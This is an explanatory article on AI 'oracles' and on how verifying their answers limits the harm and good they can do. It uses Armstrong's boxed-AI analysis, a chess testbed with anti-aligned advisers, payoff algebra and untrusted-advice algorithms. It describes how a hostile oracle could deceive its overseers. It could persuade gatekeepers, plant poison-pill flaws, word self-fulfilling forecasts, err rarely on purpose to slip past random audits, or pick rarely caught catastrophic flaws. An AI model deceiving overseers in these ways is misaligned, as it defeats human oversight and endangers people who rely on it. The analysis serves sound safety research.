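# How checking an AI oracle's answers limits the harm and the good it can do

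## Oracles, advisers and what it means to check an answer

In writing on AI safety, an oracle is an artificial intelligence system whose only intended way of affecting the world is answering questions. A person or program, called the advisee, asks it a question, reads the answer and decides whether to act. Researchers proposed the design to get some use out of a machine much more intelligent than its makers before anyone knows whether its goals match theirs. But an advisee who needs such a machine is usually not skilled enough at the task to tell a very good answer from a disastrous one. The harm and the good an oracle can do therefore depend heavily on what the advisee can check.

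The word has a second, more modest use. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, separate the superintelligent system that only answers questions from the "domain-specific oracle", a component that people or other programs consult about one field, such as the software that solves integrals for physicists. The argument about checking applies to both, since all it needs is an oracle that beats the advisee at the task in hand. (Complexity theorists also speak of oracles, meaning an imaginary black box that solves some problem in a single step. That is a different idea.)

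### Why anyone would want one

LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name, while EA Forum's *Oracle AI* says only that he "apparently" proposed the idea. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the oracle with two more ambitious designs, the genie and the sovereign. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, explains that a genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts in the world on its own, possibly to pursue long-range aims. A pocket calculator counts as a narrow superintelligent oracle.

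The main academic treatment is an earlier paper, *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012). They concluded that such a limited AI might be safer than an unrestricted one but "still remains potentially dangerous". Armstrong set out the positive case in a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. He argues that a machine with no manipulators and no factory has far fewer clever ways to escape, and that its designers would find it easier to agree on what it should do. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to build their own values into an autonomous AI and would never settle on one list, but they would all describe a safe oracle as a machine that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong uses the length of the description as a rough measure of difficulty and rates the oracle as many orders of magnitude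 easier, though he warns against reading this too literally.

The warning is needed because a short description of good behaviour doesn't guarantee that a machine will follow it. Armstrong grants that writing a utility function to make an oracle friendly is "not much simpler" than doing so for AI in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised a related objection to the hope that a system which only answers questions will need no goals. Such a system has to choose what to learn, how to think and which of all possible answers to give, and in the passage quoted in *Superintelligence 15*, he argues that it cannot choose well without goals of some kind. In *Dreams of Friendliness* he calls a powerful optimiser with alien values "a very scary thing", even one whose only goal is to answer questions.

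Researchers still make this proposal despite these objections. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) cites the "Scientist AI" of Yoshua Bengio and co-authors (2025) as a prominent recent argument for building such a system. Scientist AI pairs a model of the world with a question-answering engine.

### How answers alone can do harm

An oracle that can only send text can still persuade the people who read it. Armstrong regards social engineering as its most dangerous tool, because it could promise an end to poverty or disease and find the weak spot of each person who guards it. His evidence is five role-plays in which Yudkowsky played a boxed AI and tried to persuade a gatekeeper to release him. He succeeded three times, although each gatekeeper stood to gain ten dollars by refusing. Five informal games with such a small stake prove little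 about how often this would work, but they show that a human can sometimes do it with words alone, and the worry is that an oracle would be much more persuasive.

An oracle could also do harm without persuading anyone. It might supply a design for a valuable technology that contains a hidden flaw, which Armstrong calls a "poison pill". A society might come to depend on its oracle so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off. Restricting the output to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" slows manipulation, but Armstrong notes that the oracle could still use the content of its answers to push human development in a direction it chooses. Sarma and Hay add that an oracle could use hard-to-verify answers to carry out an intricate plan without the user's knowledge.

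*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle rewarded for predictions that come true may, if it has much freedom of phrasing, choose wording that makes them come true. For example, a published forecast of a bank run can start one if it is worded the right way. Anyone who later compared the forecast with events would judge it correct.

Checking answers is a direct defence against the poison pill, because the fault lies in the answer and a good enough inspection would find it. Checking doesn't protect against dependence, and it helps against persuasion only if the advisee carries out the check and abides by the result.

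Armstrong proposed checking the oracle's record rather than the particular answer someone is about to use. People would ask only questions they could solve themselves given enough time, then pick a thousand of the oracle's answers at random and test those exhaustively. The choice has to be random, and made after the oracle has answered, because an oracle that can guess which answers will be tested can behave well on those. This method gives a good estimate of how often the oracle goes wrong, but it is much weaker against an oracle that goes wrong rarely and on purpose. If one answer in 10,000 is deliberately wrong, a thousand random tests will miss every such answer about 90 per cent of the time. An advisee using such an oracle therefore has to examine the particular answer it is about to act on.

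### A chess player with an adviser of unknown loyalty

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) turns this predicament into a chess game in which an oracle advises only one of the two players. The oracle is chosen at random to be either aligned, giving advice meant to help that player win, or anti-aligned, giving advice meant to make them lose. Both kinds of oracle are far stronger at chess than either player. The advised player knows the odds of getting each kind but not which one they have.

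The paper is a proposal, and other researchers later ran experiments along these lines. All four parties (advisee, opponent and the two oracles) would be programs that learn by playing, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone. The oracles would be stronger because they have more computing power. Before every move, the oracle sends a message suggesting one move, several moves, or moves with reasons. The advisee and opponent should be about equally strong without help, so that the results show any benefit from the oracle. The opponent trains with no information that oracles exist, because Miller and colleagues expect people's first questions to a powerful oracle to be about the natural world, which does not adapt to the oracle's advice. Humans could later replace the advisee program.

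What the advisee would do without the oracle is its default. In chess that means playing its own move, and the default is the baseline for measuring both harm and benefit. Let $d$ be the advisee's chance of winning by default, $a$ its chance if it always obeys an aligned oracle, $b$ its chance if it always obeys an anti-aligned one, and $p$ the probability that the oracle is aligned. Obeying without any evaluation, or blind following, beats the default only when

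$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b > d, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{d-b}{a-b}.$$

With invented but reasonable numbers, $d = 0.5$, $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.05$, the oracle must be aligned with a probability above one half. In a nearly lost position, with $d = 0.1$, about 6 per cent is enough, since the player has little to lose. Miller and colleagues give a simpler case. A prize lies behind one of $N$ doors, the advisee may open one, and only the oracle knows where the prize is. Here the threshold is $1/N$. They set such cases aside as uninstructive and fix the odds in the chess game so that always ignoring the oracle is better than always obeying it. The question is then whether a player can do better than both policies by judging the advice move by move. If a trained advisee ignored its oracle whenever the chance of alignment fell below 40 per cent, they would consider that worse news for oracles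 in general than a cut-off of 20 per cent.

An anti-aligned oracle in this game cannot just recommend blunders, because the advisee would recognize them, stop listening, and play on at its default strength. Harmful advice has to look good when the advisee chooses its move and turn out badly several moves later, once the opponent can exploit it. Whether a move looks good depends on the player, so the oracle needs a model of what this player will overlook. If the opponent misses the refutation, however, the advisee may notice it in time and realize that the oracle is working against it. And if the oracle offers strong moves at first to win the advisee's trust, it may leave the advisee in a position too strong to lose.

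The aligned oracle has a less obvious problem, which is that the best move can look absurd to a human player. Computers have worked out perfect play for endgames with few pieces, and it is full of such moves. A player who suspects treachery has good reason to refuse a move they can't understand, however strong it is. The oracle can't solve this by reassuring the player, because an anti-aligned oracle could give the same reassurances. So it may do more good by suggesting a sound move that the player can follow than by suggesting the best move and having it rejected. Some of the oracle's superior skill is then wasted, and how much depends on what the player can work out unaided.

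### Soundness, completeness and cost

A check is any procedure by which the advisee tests a proposed answer to a question before acting on it, such as a calculation, a laboratory trial or ten minutes' thought at the chessboard. The check either accepts or rejects the answer, and after a rejection the advisee falls back on its default. An answer is bad if acting on it would leave the advisee worse off than the default, and good if it would leave the advisee better off. A check is sound if it rejects bad answers and complete if it accepts good ones. A bad answer that passes is a false acceptance, and a good answer that fails is a false rejection. Checking also takes time, money or computation, whether or not the answer is useful.

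Factoring shows how much less work it can take to check an answer than to find it. To find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, someone working by hand might try dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on through the primes, and would succeed on the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Someone given 83 and 97 by an oracle needs only one multiplication to check them. The gap widens fast as the numbers grow. For a 200-digit number with two 100-digit prime factors, schoolbook multiplication takes about 10,000 single-digit products, while trial division would have to test nearly all the primes below the smaller factor, which is more than any computer could. Better factoring methods exist, but nobody has published one for ordinary computers that stays practical as the numbers grow.

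Multiplying the pair out is a sound and complete test of whether the factors are right. An advisee in a hurry might check only that the product of their last digits ends in 1, as 8,051 does. This check never rejects a correct pair, but it also accepts 61 and 131, whose product is 7,991. A cautious advisee might accept only products it knows by heart from the twelve-times table. That check never accepts a wrong pair, but it rejects every pair offered for 8,051, so no oracle could help the advisee factor that number.

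The general pattern takes a line of algebra. Write $u(y)$ for the value to the advisee of acting on answer $y$, $d$ again for the value of the default, $c$ for the cost of the check, and $A$ for the accepted set, meaning all the answers that would pass. An advisee that acts on whatever passes ends up with

$$\min\bigl(d,\ \min_{y\in A} u(y)\bigr) - c \quad\text{or}\quad \max\bigl(d,\ \max_{y\in A} u(y)\bigr) - c,$$

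the former if the oracle is anti-aligned and the latter if it is aligned, supposing that each oracle can find the answer that suits it best. The hostile oracle's power depends on the worst answer in the accepted set, and the friendly oracle's on the best. An unsound check lets harm through, because an anti-aligned oracle will go looking for the bad answers that pass. An incomplete or narrow check keeps benefit out, because an aligned oracle can help only with the good answers that pass.

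A check's average accuracy can therefore be a poor guide to its safety. A test that wrongly passes one random answer in a million is excellent against honest mistakes, but it may be useless against an oracle that can find such an answer.

Miller and colleagues distinguish answers that the advisee can check easily, answers it can check only within a limited set, and answers it can check only with some probability. Few answers are as easy to check as a factorization. Scott Aaronson's blog post *The NP genie* takes its name from NP, the class of problems for which a correct "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to verify. In a comment on the post, Ernest Davis doubted that the Ark of the Covenant belonged among the examples, because it was unclear how anyone who dug up the real Ark could confirm it. Chess moves fall between these two cases. With six pieces or fewer on the board, a player with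 the complete endgame tables can look up whether a suggested move is right. In a crowded middlegame, the same player can only calculate some of the replies and form an impression.

### What the model takes for granted

All of this assumes that the oracle acts only through its answers. An oracle that could reach the internet, or alter the computer on which the check runs, could do harm without getting a bad answer accepted. Whether engineers could restrict a very capable system in this way is a separate question. Mattsson and colleagues ask why such a system would not act in the world directly or tamper with its containment.

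The model also assumes that the oracle can deceive the advisee about which move is good, but cannot make the advisee play a move that the advisee believes is bad. Miller and colleagues name this as a limit of their proposal, because practice with chess oracles would not prepare people for a machine able to "hack its human controllers' brains". The assumption is easier to grant when the check does not involve reading the oracle's arguments. A program that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with a third cannot be persuaded, whereas a person weighing the oracle's reasons for a queen sacrifice could be swayed by whatever the oracle writes.

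In the model, harm means harm to the advisee. An oracle can also harm other people by helping a malicious advisee, and checking doesn't protect them, because the answers are correct and the advisee wants them. Mattsson and colleagues study this related problem with a well-meaning oracle whose advice reaches both a defender and an attacker. They prove that, in a broad class of two-player games, advice that always lets the defender work out her best strategy also lets an equally capable attacker work out his.

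Finally, the chess game has only two kinds of oracle, wholly for the advisee or wholly against it, and the advisee knows the odds of each. Real systems could have aims that differ from the advisee's without being directly opposed to them. Miller and colleagues suggest also testing an oracle whose only goal is for the opponent's queen to be captured at some point in the game, regardless of who wins.

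## When answers can be checked fully or only in part

Chess complicates the study of checking because a move's value depends on how the opponent replies. Near the end of their paper, Miller and colleagues sketch a simpler task with no opponent. The advisee picks an input to a mathematical function and receives the output as its payoff. The oracle suggests an input, and the key factor is how well the advisee can work out the output before choosing.

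The distinction between easy, limited and probabilistic checking comes from only a few sentences in the paper. When checking is easy, the anti-aligned oracle is "limited to wasting a small amount of the advisee's time". When the advisee can check only a limited set of inputs, the friendly oracle will probably search that set for the best solution. The paper describes the probabilistic case as the most interesting. It gives no formulas or payoffs for these cases, but simple arithmetic is enough for full and partial checking.

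### Payoffs under full and partial checking

Suppose an engineer has to choose the settings for a chemical plant, and the payoff is the plant's profit. The engineer's own choice, the default, would yield 50. The best possible settings would yield 100 and the worst 0. A simulator predicts the profit exactly for any settings it covers, and each run costs 1.

If the simulator covers all settings, the engineer can run it on whatever the oracle suggests and adopt the suggestion only if the profit exceeds 50. An aligned oracle suggests the best settings, and the engineer gains 49 after paying for the run. If an anti-aligned oracle suggests terrible settings, the engineer rejects them and loses only the 1 paid for the run.

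Now suppose the simulator works only at moderate temperatures, where the best settings yield 70, and the engineer refuses anything outside that range. An aligned oracle can now add only 19. It may know of settings worth 100, but the engineer would reject them. An anti-aligned oracle still lowers the engineer's result by 1. The narrower check therefore reduces the benefit from an aligned oracle by 30 without reducing the harm from an anti-aligned one.

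This safety depends on refusing every answer that the simulator doesn't cover. An engineer who simulated what it could and trusted the rest would be as exposed as one who never checked, since a hostile oracle could suggest a disastrous high-temperature setting. Some tasks make it impractical to refuse every answer that can't be fully checked. Miller and colleagues also imagine an advisee designing the cheapest bridge that survives a given stress in a physics simulation, while an anti-aligned oracle tries to hide a flaw in the design. Any stress test leaves out some of a bridge's properties, so an advisee who insisted on testing everything might never accept a design.

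With $p$ again the probability that the oracle is aligned, the engineer's policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Gain if aligned | Gain if anti-aligned | Beats ignoring the oracle when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the oracle | 0 | 0 | n/a |
| Check any answer (full simulator) | +49 | −1 | $p > 0.02$ |
| Accept only checkable answers (limited simulator) | +19 | −1 | $p > 0.05$ |
| Follow blindly | +50 | −50 | $p > 0.5$ |

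An engineer with the limited simulator has to choose between the last two policies. Blind following is better on average when

$$50p - 50(1-p) > 19p - (1-p), \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{49}{80} \approx 0.61.$$

More generally, let $a$, $b$ and $d$ be the payoffs from the best answer, the worst answer and the default, $s$ the payoff from the best checkable answer, and $c$ the cost of a check. Blind following then wins when

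$$p > \frac{d-b-c}{(a-s)+(d-b)}.$$

The more settings the engineer can check, the harder it is to justify trusting the oracle without checking. If the best checkable settings were worth 90 instead of 70, the engineer should stop checking only if the probability that the oracle is aligned is above about 0.82. With the full simulator, that threshold rises to 0.98, above which the expected loss from a hostile answer is smaller than the price of a run.

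### When it pays to follow blindly

Sometimes the advisee cannot check the answer at all. In the game with a prize behind one of $N$ doors, guessing wins with probability $1/N$ and obeying wins with probability $p$, so obeying is better when $p$ is above the threshold of $1/N$. With twenty doors, an oracle that is 90 per cent likely to be hostile still doubles the advisee's chance of winning, from 5 to 10 per cent. A hostile oracle can do little harm here because the advisee would have only a 5 per cent chance of winning without it.

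Below the threshold, a hostile oracle can ensure that the advisee does no better than guess. If $p$ is 1 per cent and a hostile oracle always names an empty door, the advisee can improve its chance very slightly, to 5.2 per cent, by avoiding that door. But the oracle can prevent this by naming the prize door about 4 per cent of the time, which makes the named door as likely as any other to have the prize.

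The same reasoning applies to the nearly lost chess game and to an engineer in a similar position. If the engineer's default were worth 5 instead of 50, following the oracle blindly would beat ignoring it at any $p$ above 0.05. It would also beat accepting only checkable answers at any $p$ above about 0.11, even though the engineer could still use the limited simulator to reach 70 safely with an aligned oracle.

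An advisee in trouble has good reason to gamble only if things can't get much worse. A chess player can't do worse than lose, but if the worst settings blew up the plant, for a loss of 1,000, the same desperate engineer should obey blindly only if the oracle were at least 91 per cent likely to be aligned.

Miller and colleagues propose two ways to keep such cases out of their experiments. The experimenters could track how likely the advisee thinks it is to win and compare that with whether the advice changes its move. Or they could use a version of Go in which the player tries to maximize its final score instead of its chance of winning, so that it nearly always has points left to lose.

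### How the default decides what counts as harm

All these gains and losses are measured from what the engineer would have earned alone. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) use this kind of comparison to give general definitions of harm and benefit. An action harms someone by as much as they would have been better off if the agent had taken a chosen default action instead, and benefits them by as much as they would have been worse off. The expected gain over the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm.

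Two choices with the same expected gain can do very different amounts of harm. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent of patients survive. The first treatment kills nobody, but 10 per cent of all patients die from the second when they would have survived untreated.

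The engineer faces a similar choice when the oracle is aligned with probability $p = 49/80$, or about 0.61. Blind following and accepting only checkable answers then both gain 11.25 on average, but the expected harm is about 19.4 for blind following and about 0.4 for accepting only checkable answers. Richens and colleagues allow a decision-maker to give harm extra weight. If the engineer counts each unit of harm twice, the probability above which blind following is the better policy rises from about 0.61 to about 0.76.

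People can also disagree about which default to use. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) also define harm by comparing outcomes with a default, and they see this room for disagreement as a strength of their definition. They describe a system that reads brain scans more accurately than doctors do overall but misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with the probable outcome of a human diagnosis. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes possible under that policy.

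The same kind of dispute can arise over an oracle whose answer passes a perfect check. Suppose it suggests settings worth 60 and the simulator confirms the figure. After the cost of the run, this is 9 better than the engineer's original plan. But without the oracle, the engineer might have kept experimenting and ended up with 80 after all costs. By that standard, the advice did 21 of harm. Testing the suggested settings can't reveal this loss, because it depends on settings that nobody tried. An anti-aligned oracle would then have a reason to offer a mediocre answer that passes the check instead of a terrible one that fails.

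Lost time raises a similar problem. Miller and colleagues can call the waste small because nothing urgent is waiting in their example. If the plant stood idle during each simulation and the delay cost 20, full checking would gain 30 with an aligned oracle and lose 20 with a hostile one, so the oracle would be worth consulting only if $p$ exceeded 0.4. The guarantee that a hostile oracle can waste only the cost of a check therefore depends on how accurately that cost is estimated, and the estimate should include the value of whatever the advisee would otherwise have done with the time.

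### Between refusing and obeying

So far the engineer has either adopted a suggestion or rejected it. In many decisions, an advisee can also let advice influence the choice without fully determining it. Computer scientists study how much this can achieve in work on algorithms with untrusted predictions.

A standard example is ski rental. A skier can rent skis for 1 a day or buy them for $b$, and doesn't know how long the season will last. Someone who knew would pay the smaller of $b$ and the number of days skied. Without a forecast, the best fixed rule is to rent for $b-1$ days and buy on day $b$, which always costs less than twice the optimum.

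*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of their 2018 conference paper) adds a forecast of the season's length. A skier who follows the forecast completely buys on the first day if it predicts $b$ days or more, and otherwise never buys. When the forecast is right, the skier pays the optimum. But if it wrongly predicts a short season, the skier keeps renting for as long as the season lasts, and the cost can exceed any fixed multiple of the optimum.

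Their alternative lets the forecast influence the purchase date but not fully determine it. The skier picks a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, with a smaller number meaning more trust in the forecast. The skier then buys on day $\lambda b$ if the forecast is for a long season and on day $b/\lambda$ if it is for a short one, rounding up in each case. The cost is at most $1+\lambda$ times the optimum if the forecast is right, and at most $1+1/\lambda$ times the optimum however wrong it is.

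*Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, works through an example with $b = 100$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, where the guarantees are 1.5 and 3. The skier buys on day 50 if the forecast is for a long season and on day 200 if it is for a short one. If a long season is forecast correctly, the skier rents for 49 days and then buys, paying 149 where the optimum is 100. A hostile forecaster would predict a long season when the last day of skiing is day 50. The skier again pays 149, but renting throughout would have cost only 50. If the forecaster falsely predicts a short season, the skier pays at most 299 where the optimum is 100.

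This skier is safer than one who follows the forecast and, if the forecaster is honest, can do better than one who ignores it. But in the worst case this skier spends three times the optimum, rather than the two times risked by ignoring the forecast. Waiting until day 50 also partly checks the forecast, because by then the skier has seen the season last that long.

An advisee who knows the odds can use them to set $\lambda$. If the forecaster is honest with probability $p$ and otherwise as damaging as possible, the average of the two guarantees is

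$$p(1+\lambda) + (1-p)\left(1+\frac{1}{\lambda}\right),$$

which is smallest at $\lambda = \sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ when $p$ is at least one half. For $p = 0.8$ this gives $\lambda = 0.5$ and an average guarantee of 1.8, against 2 for a skier who ignores the forecast. At $p = 0.5$ it gives $\lambda = 1$, which means buying on day $b$ whatever the forecast. *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) credits Benomar and Perchet (2023) with a related analysis, in which the skier knows how likely the forecast is to be right and chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the expected cost.

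Tossing a coin to decide whether to obey is a much worse compromise. Zhao and colleagues point out that if the worst-case loss from obeying is unlimited, it is still unlimited when obeying with any fixed probability. In the plant, an engineer who obeyed half the time would gain 25 on average with an aligned oracle and lose 25 on average with a hostile one. This halves both the gain and the loss, but the oracle is still worth using only if it is more likely than not to be aligned.

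### What later work on untrusted advice adds

Kumar and colleagues had in mind a forecasting program that makes mistakes. In *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice*, Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues (2019) let a malicious adversary choose the false advice, which is much closer to an anti-aligned oracle. They describe each policy by two numbers: its worst cost relative to the optimum when the advice is trustworthy, and the same ratio when it is not. In ski rental, obeying the advice gives $(1, \infty)$ and ignoring it gives $(2, 2)$.

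Wei and Zhang (2020), in *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms*, give a short proof that, for large $b$, no rule without randomness can beat this one on both counts. If the forecast is for a very long season, a skier who wants to pay at most $1+\lambda$ times the optimum when the forecast is right has to buy by about day $\lambda b$. But the forecaster can make the same forecast when the season will end on the day the skier buys. The skier can't tell the two cases apart in time, and in the second pays about $1+1/\lambda$ times the optimum.

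More detailed advice doesn't help in ski rental either. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a single bit, stating whether the season will last fewer than $b$ days, is enough for the best possible trade-off. But they also prove that no fixed number of bits is enough for the best trade-off in online bidding, where a player submits rising bids until one reaches a hidden number.

If the skier draws the purchase date at random from a suitable distribution, the guarantees at $\lambda = 0.5$ improve from 1.5 and 3 to about 1.27 and 2.54 when $b$ is large. The improved figures apply to the average cost, and they assume that whoever chooses the forecast and the season can't foresee the draw. An oracle that could predict the draw would remove the advantage.

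An advisee can also begin with the worst outcome it is willing to tolerate. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) shows that, for any $r$ of at least 2, the purchase dates that keep the cost within $r$ times the optimum whatever happens run from $b/(r-1)$ to $b(r-1)$. The best guarantee when the forecast is right is then $r/(r-1)$, so a skier who can tolerate five times the optimum can get within 1.25 times it with an honest forecaster. Accepting a slightly weaker guarantee for good advice can sometimes improve the guarantee for bad advice a good deal. For bin packing, which means fitting items into as few bins as possible as they arrive, a method from Angelopoulos and colleagues guarantees 1.5 times the optimum with good advice and 6 times with bad. Relaxing the first figure to 1.55 lowers the second to 5.1.

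Some researchers give the skier richer forecasts. In *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, Cui and Dinitz (2026) use a probability distribution over season lengths as the forecast. Their rule costs more than the best policy by an amount of order $\sqrt{b}$ if the distribution is right and at most of order $b \log b$ if it is arbitrarily wrong, and the skier doesn't need to know how accurate the forecast is. In *Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions* (2023), the forecast is an interval that contains the truth with a given probability. This helps if the advisee trusts the source of that probability, but a hostile oracle could lie about its reliability as easily as about the season.

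Random obedience becomes more attractive when an advisee makes many small decisions. *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each piece of advice is independently adversarial with probability $\beta$ and otherwise the best available. Its rule follows each piece of advice with probability $\tau$ and otherwise does what the program would have done alone. The paper applies this rule to caching, where a computer must choose which page to remove when its fast memory is full. With room for 100 pages and $\tau = 0.5$, the expected number of pages loaded is guaranteed to be at most 4 times the minimum possible if all the advice is good and about 21 times if it is all bad, compared with about 10 times without advice.

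Dallot and colleagues' rule avoids the problem with coin tosses partly because it assumes that the advice is always something the original program might have done, which limits the damage from any one decision. Their set-up also differs from that of Miller and colleagues, whose oracle's loyalty stays the same throughout the game. Dallot and colleagues consider their model a poor fit for one-off choices such as ski rental.

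Zhao and colleagues describe several limits on all such guarantees. The designs that blend advice with an independent rule need a rule that performs tolerably without advice, and nobody has such a rule for many of the questions people would most like to ask an oracle. The standard calculations don't count the resources needed to obtain the advice. A guarantee for one program doesn't automatically carry over to a chain of programs that pass their outputs to one another. A language model's free-form answers have no guarantee until someone defines what counts as an error and proves a new theorem.

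In ski rental, using the forecast makes the skier's worst case worse, but using predictions doesn't always have this effect. *Learning-Augmented Query Policies* (Erlebach, de Lima and colleagues, 2020) studies advisees who can look up the true facts for a fee. Suppose a buyer knows that one product costs between 10 and 30 and another between 20 and 40, and wants to identify the cheaper one with as few enquiries as possible. If the first costs 15, the buyer can stop. If it costs 25, the buyer must also ask about the second, and may discover that asking about the second alone would have been enough. Without predictions, no fixed rule can guarantee fewer than twice the necessary number of enquiries in such problems. With predictions of the prices, the paper's method guarantees at most 1.5 times the necessary number when the predictions are right, and at most twice that number even when they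 are completely wrong.

The buyer loses nothing in the worst case because the predictions affect only the order of the enquiries. The buyer decides using prices they have looked up, so a hostile adviser can waste enquiries but can't make them choose the more expensive product. *Optimal Verification of a Minimum-Weight Basis in an Uncertainty Matroid* (2025) extends the idea to advice that consists of a complete solution. The person advised checks the solution with the smallest set of enquiries that would prove it correct.

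## When a check gives only a probability

With an exact simulator or a looked-up price, the advisee learns the truth about whatever it checks. Most checks are less conclusive. A reviewer can overlook a flaw, and a trial run can succeed by luck. Miller and colleagues regard these inconclusive checks as the most interesting case, because the advisee then has to consider both how good an answer looks and why the oracle picked it from all those that look equally good.

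### Why selected advice differs from random advice

Suppose the engineer's simulator now predicts the plant's profit only roughly. In the past, settings that it predicted would beat the default by 10 have beaten it by 8 on average, though some did much better and some were disastrous. If the engineer picked one of these settings at random, using it would be a sensible bet.

An oracle doesn't draw at random. It knows the true profit at every setting and can search all those that look 10 better than the default. An aligned oracle picks one that is really 40 better, and an anti-aligned oracle picks one that is 60 worse. The simulator gives the same reading for both. Following the advice therefore pays only if

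$$40p - 60(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > 0.6.$$

This calculation does not use the average of 8. At $p = 0.5$, the engineer would gain 8 on average from a random setting and lose 10 on average from the oracle's, although the two settings look equally good. Miller and colleagues expect either kind of oracle to offer advice that the advisee would accept from a random source. The advisee then needs a Bayesian analysis, working out what each kind of oracle would have recommended and weighting the results by how likely each kind is.

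The oracle's choice lies further from the average when it can search more options and when options that look alike differ more in their true gains. Suppose the true gains from settings that look 10 better follow a bell curve around 8, with a standard deviation of 10. Among 100 such settings, the best is typically worth about +33 and the worst about −17, so following the oracle gives an expected gain if $p$ is above about 0.34. Among a million, the extremes are about +57 and −41, and the threshold rises to about 0.42. With still more options, the threshold approaches one half. It can exceed one half if the worst outcomes are more extreme than the best, as in the first example.

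A more accurate simulator helps by narrowing this spread. With a standard deviation of 2, the threshold for a million settings falls to about 0.09. With a standard deviation of 1, even the worst of the million would probably beat the default, and the engineer could take advice from either oracle.

An advisee can correct for selection more easily when it knows the direction of the selection. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares the highest readings from a large sample with the same number of random readings, and shows that selection always helps the decision-maker for one class of distributions and always harms it for another. If an instrument's error is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1, the highest of 100 readings is almost always about 1 too high, so subtracting 1 gives nearly the exact value. But if the instrument occasionally produces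 wildly high readings, the highest of 100 is probably one of those and is nearly useless. An advisee that doesn't know the oracle's loyalty can't make this kind of correction, because it would have to revise its estimate upward for an aligned oracle and downward for an anti-aligned one.

Some evidence also suggests that people don't respond to selection as theory predicts. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment in which one participant, the researcher, could use private information to manipulate a sample to try to win approval from another, the evaluator. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly, and the researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

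### When to accept an answer that has passed

Many checks give only a pass or a fail. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a good answer passes and $\beta$ the probability that a bad one does. Suppose an aligned oracle offers a good answer, worth a gain of $G$ over the default, and an anti-aligned oracle offers a bad one, which would cost $L$. In a one-off decision, the advisee should act on an answer that passes if

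$$p\,\alpha\,G > (1-p)\,\beta\,L.$$

The left side is the expected gain from good answers that pass, and the right side is the expected loss from bad answers that pass. Answers that fail add nothing to either side, because the advisee doesn't act on them.

Suppose $p = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.9$, $G = 10$ and $L = 1{,}000$. If one bad answer in a hundred passes ($\beta = 0.01$), the expected gain is 4.5 and the expected loss is 5, so the advisee should refuse even an answer that has passed. If one in a thousand passes, the expected loss falls to 0.5 and the advisee should accept. The expected gain and loss are equal at $\beta = 0.009$.

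One loss of 1,000 cancels a hundred gains of 10, so the advisee needs to be just over 99 per cent sure that an answer is good. At $\beta = 0.01$, an answer that passes has only a 98.9 per cent chance of being good, so the advisee refuses it.

An advisee can often choose how strict to be, and a stricter pass mark usually lowers both $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Suppose a higher mark cuts $\alpha$ from 0.9 to 0.5 and $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.001. The advisee now rejects half of the good answers, but the expected result of acting on an answer that passes changes from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 2. When a bad answer would do far more harm than a good one would do good, it is usually worth rejecting some good answers to let fewer bad ones through.

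The rule so far treats $\beta$ and $L$ as single numbers, but a hostile oracle can choose among many flaws, each with its own chance of passing and its own cost. It does the most harm by choosing the flaw for which $\beta \times L$ is largest. With invented figures for the plant:

| Effect of the flawed settings | Loss, $L$ | Chance of passing, $\beta$ | $\beta \times L$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly higher fuel use | 10 | 0.3 | 3 |
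| Early wear of the equipment | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| An explosion | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 100 |

The explosion is the most effective sabotage, although the check catches it 9,999 times in 10,000. If the check were improved to catch every case of high fuel use, it would detect a much larger share of flaws, but a hostile oracle would be just as dangerous. With the same $p$, $\alpha$ and $G$ as before, the advisee needs $\beta \times L$ to be below 9 for every flaw the oracle could choose. A flaw's chance of passing therefore has to shrink at least as fast as its damage grows, and an explosion would have to pass fewer than nine times in a million. The advisee could also reduce $L$, for example by trying new settings on a small pilot plant first.

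An advisee that knows an explosion could pass the check will refuse all advice, so a hostile oracle can do no harm. The oracle would do more damage if it could commit to milder sabotage, because the advisee would then listen. But once the advisee is listening, the explosion is again the most damaging choice, so the advisee has no reason to believe the oracle will hold back.

### When repeating a check helps

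If one check leaves $\beta$ too high, the advisee may be able to run it again. A bad answer with a 10 per cent chance of passing each time has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing three times, provided the results are independent. But repeating the check also makes a good answer more likely to fail. If a good answer passes 90 per cent of the time, it has a 73 per cent chance of passing three times and only a 35 per cent chance of passing ten times.

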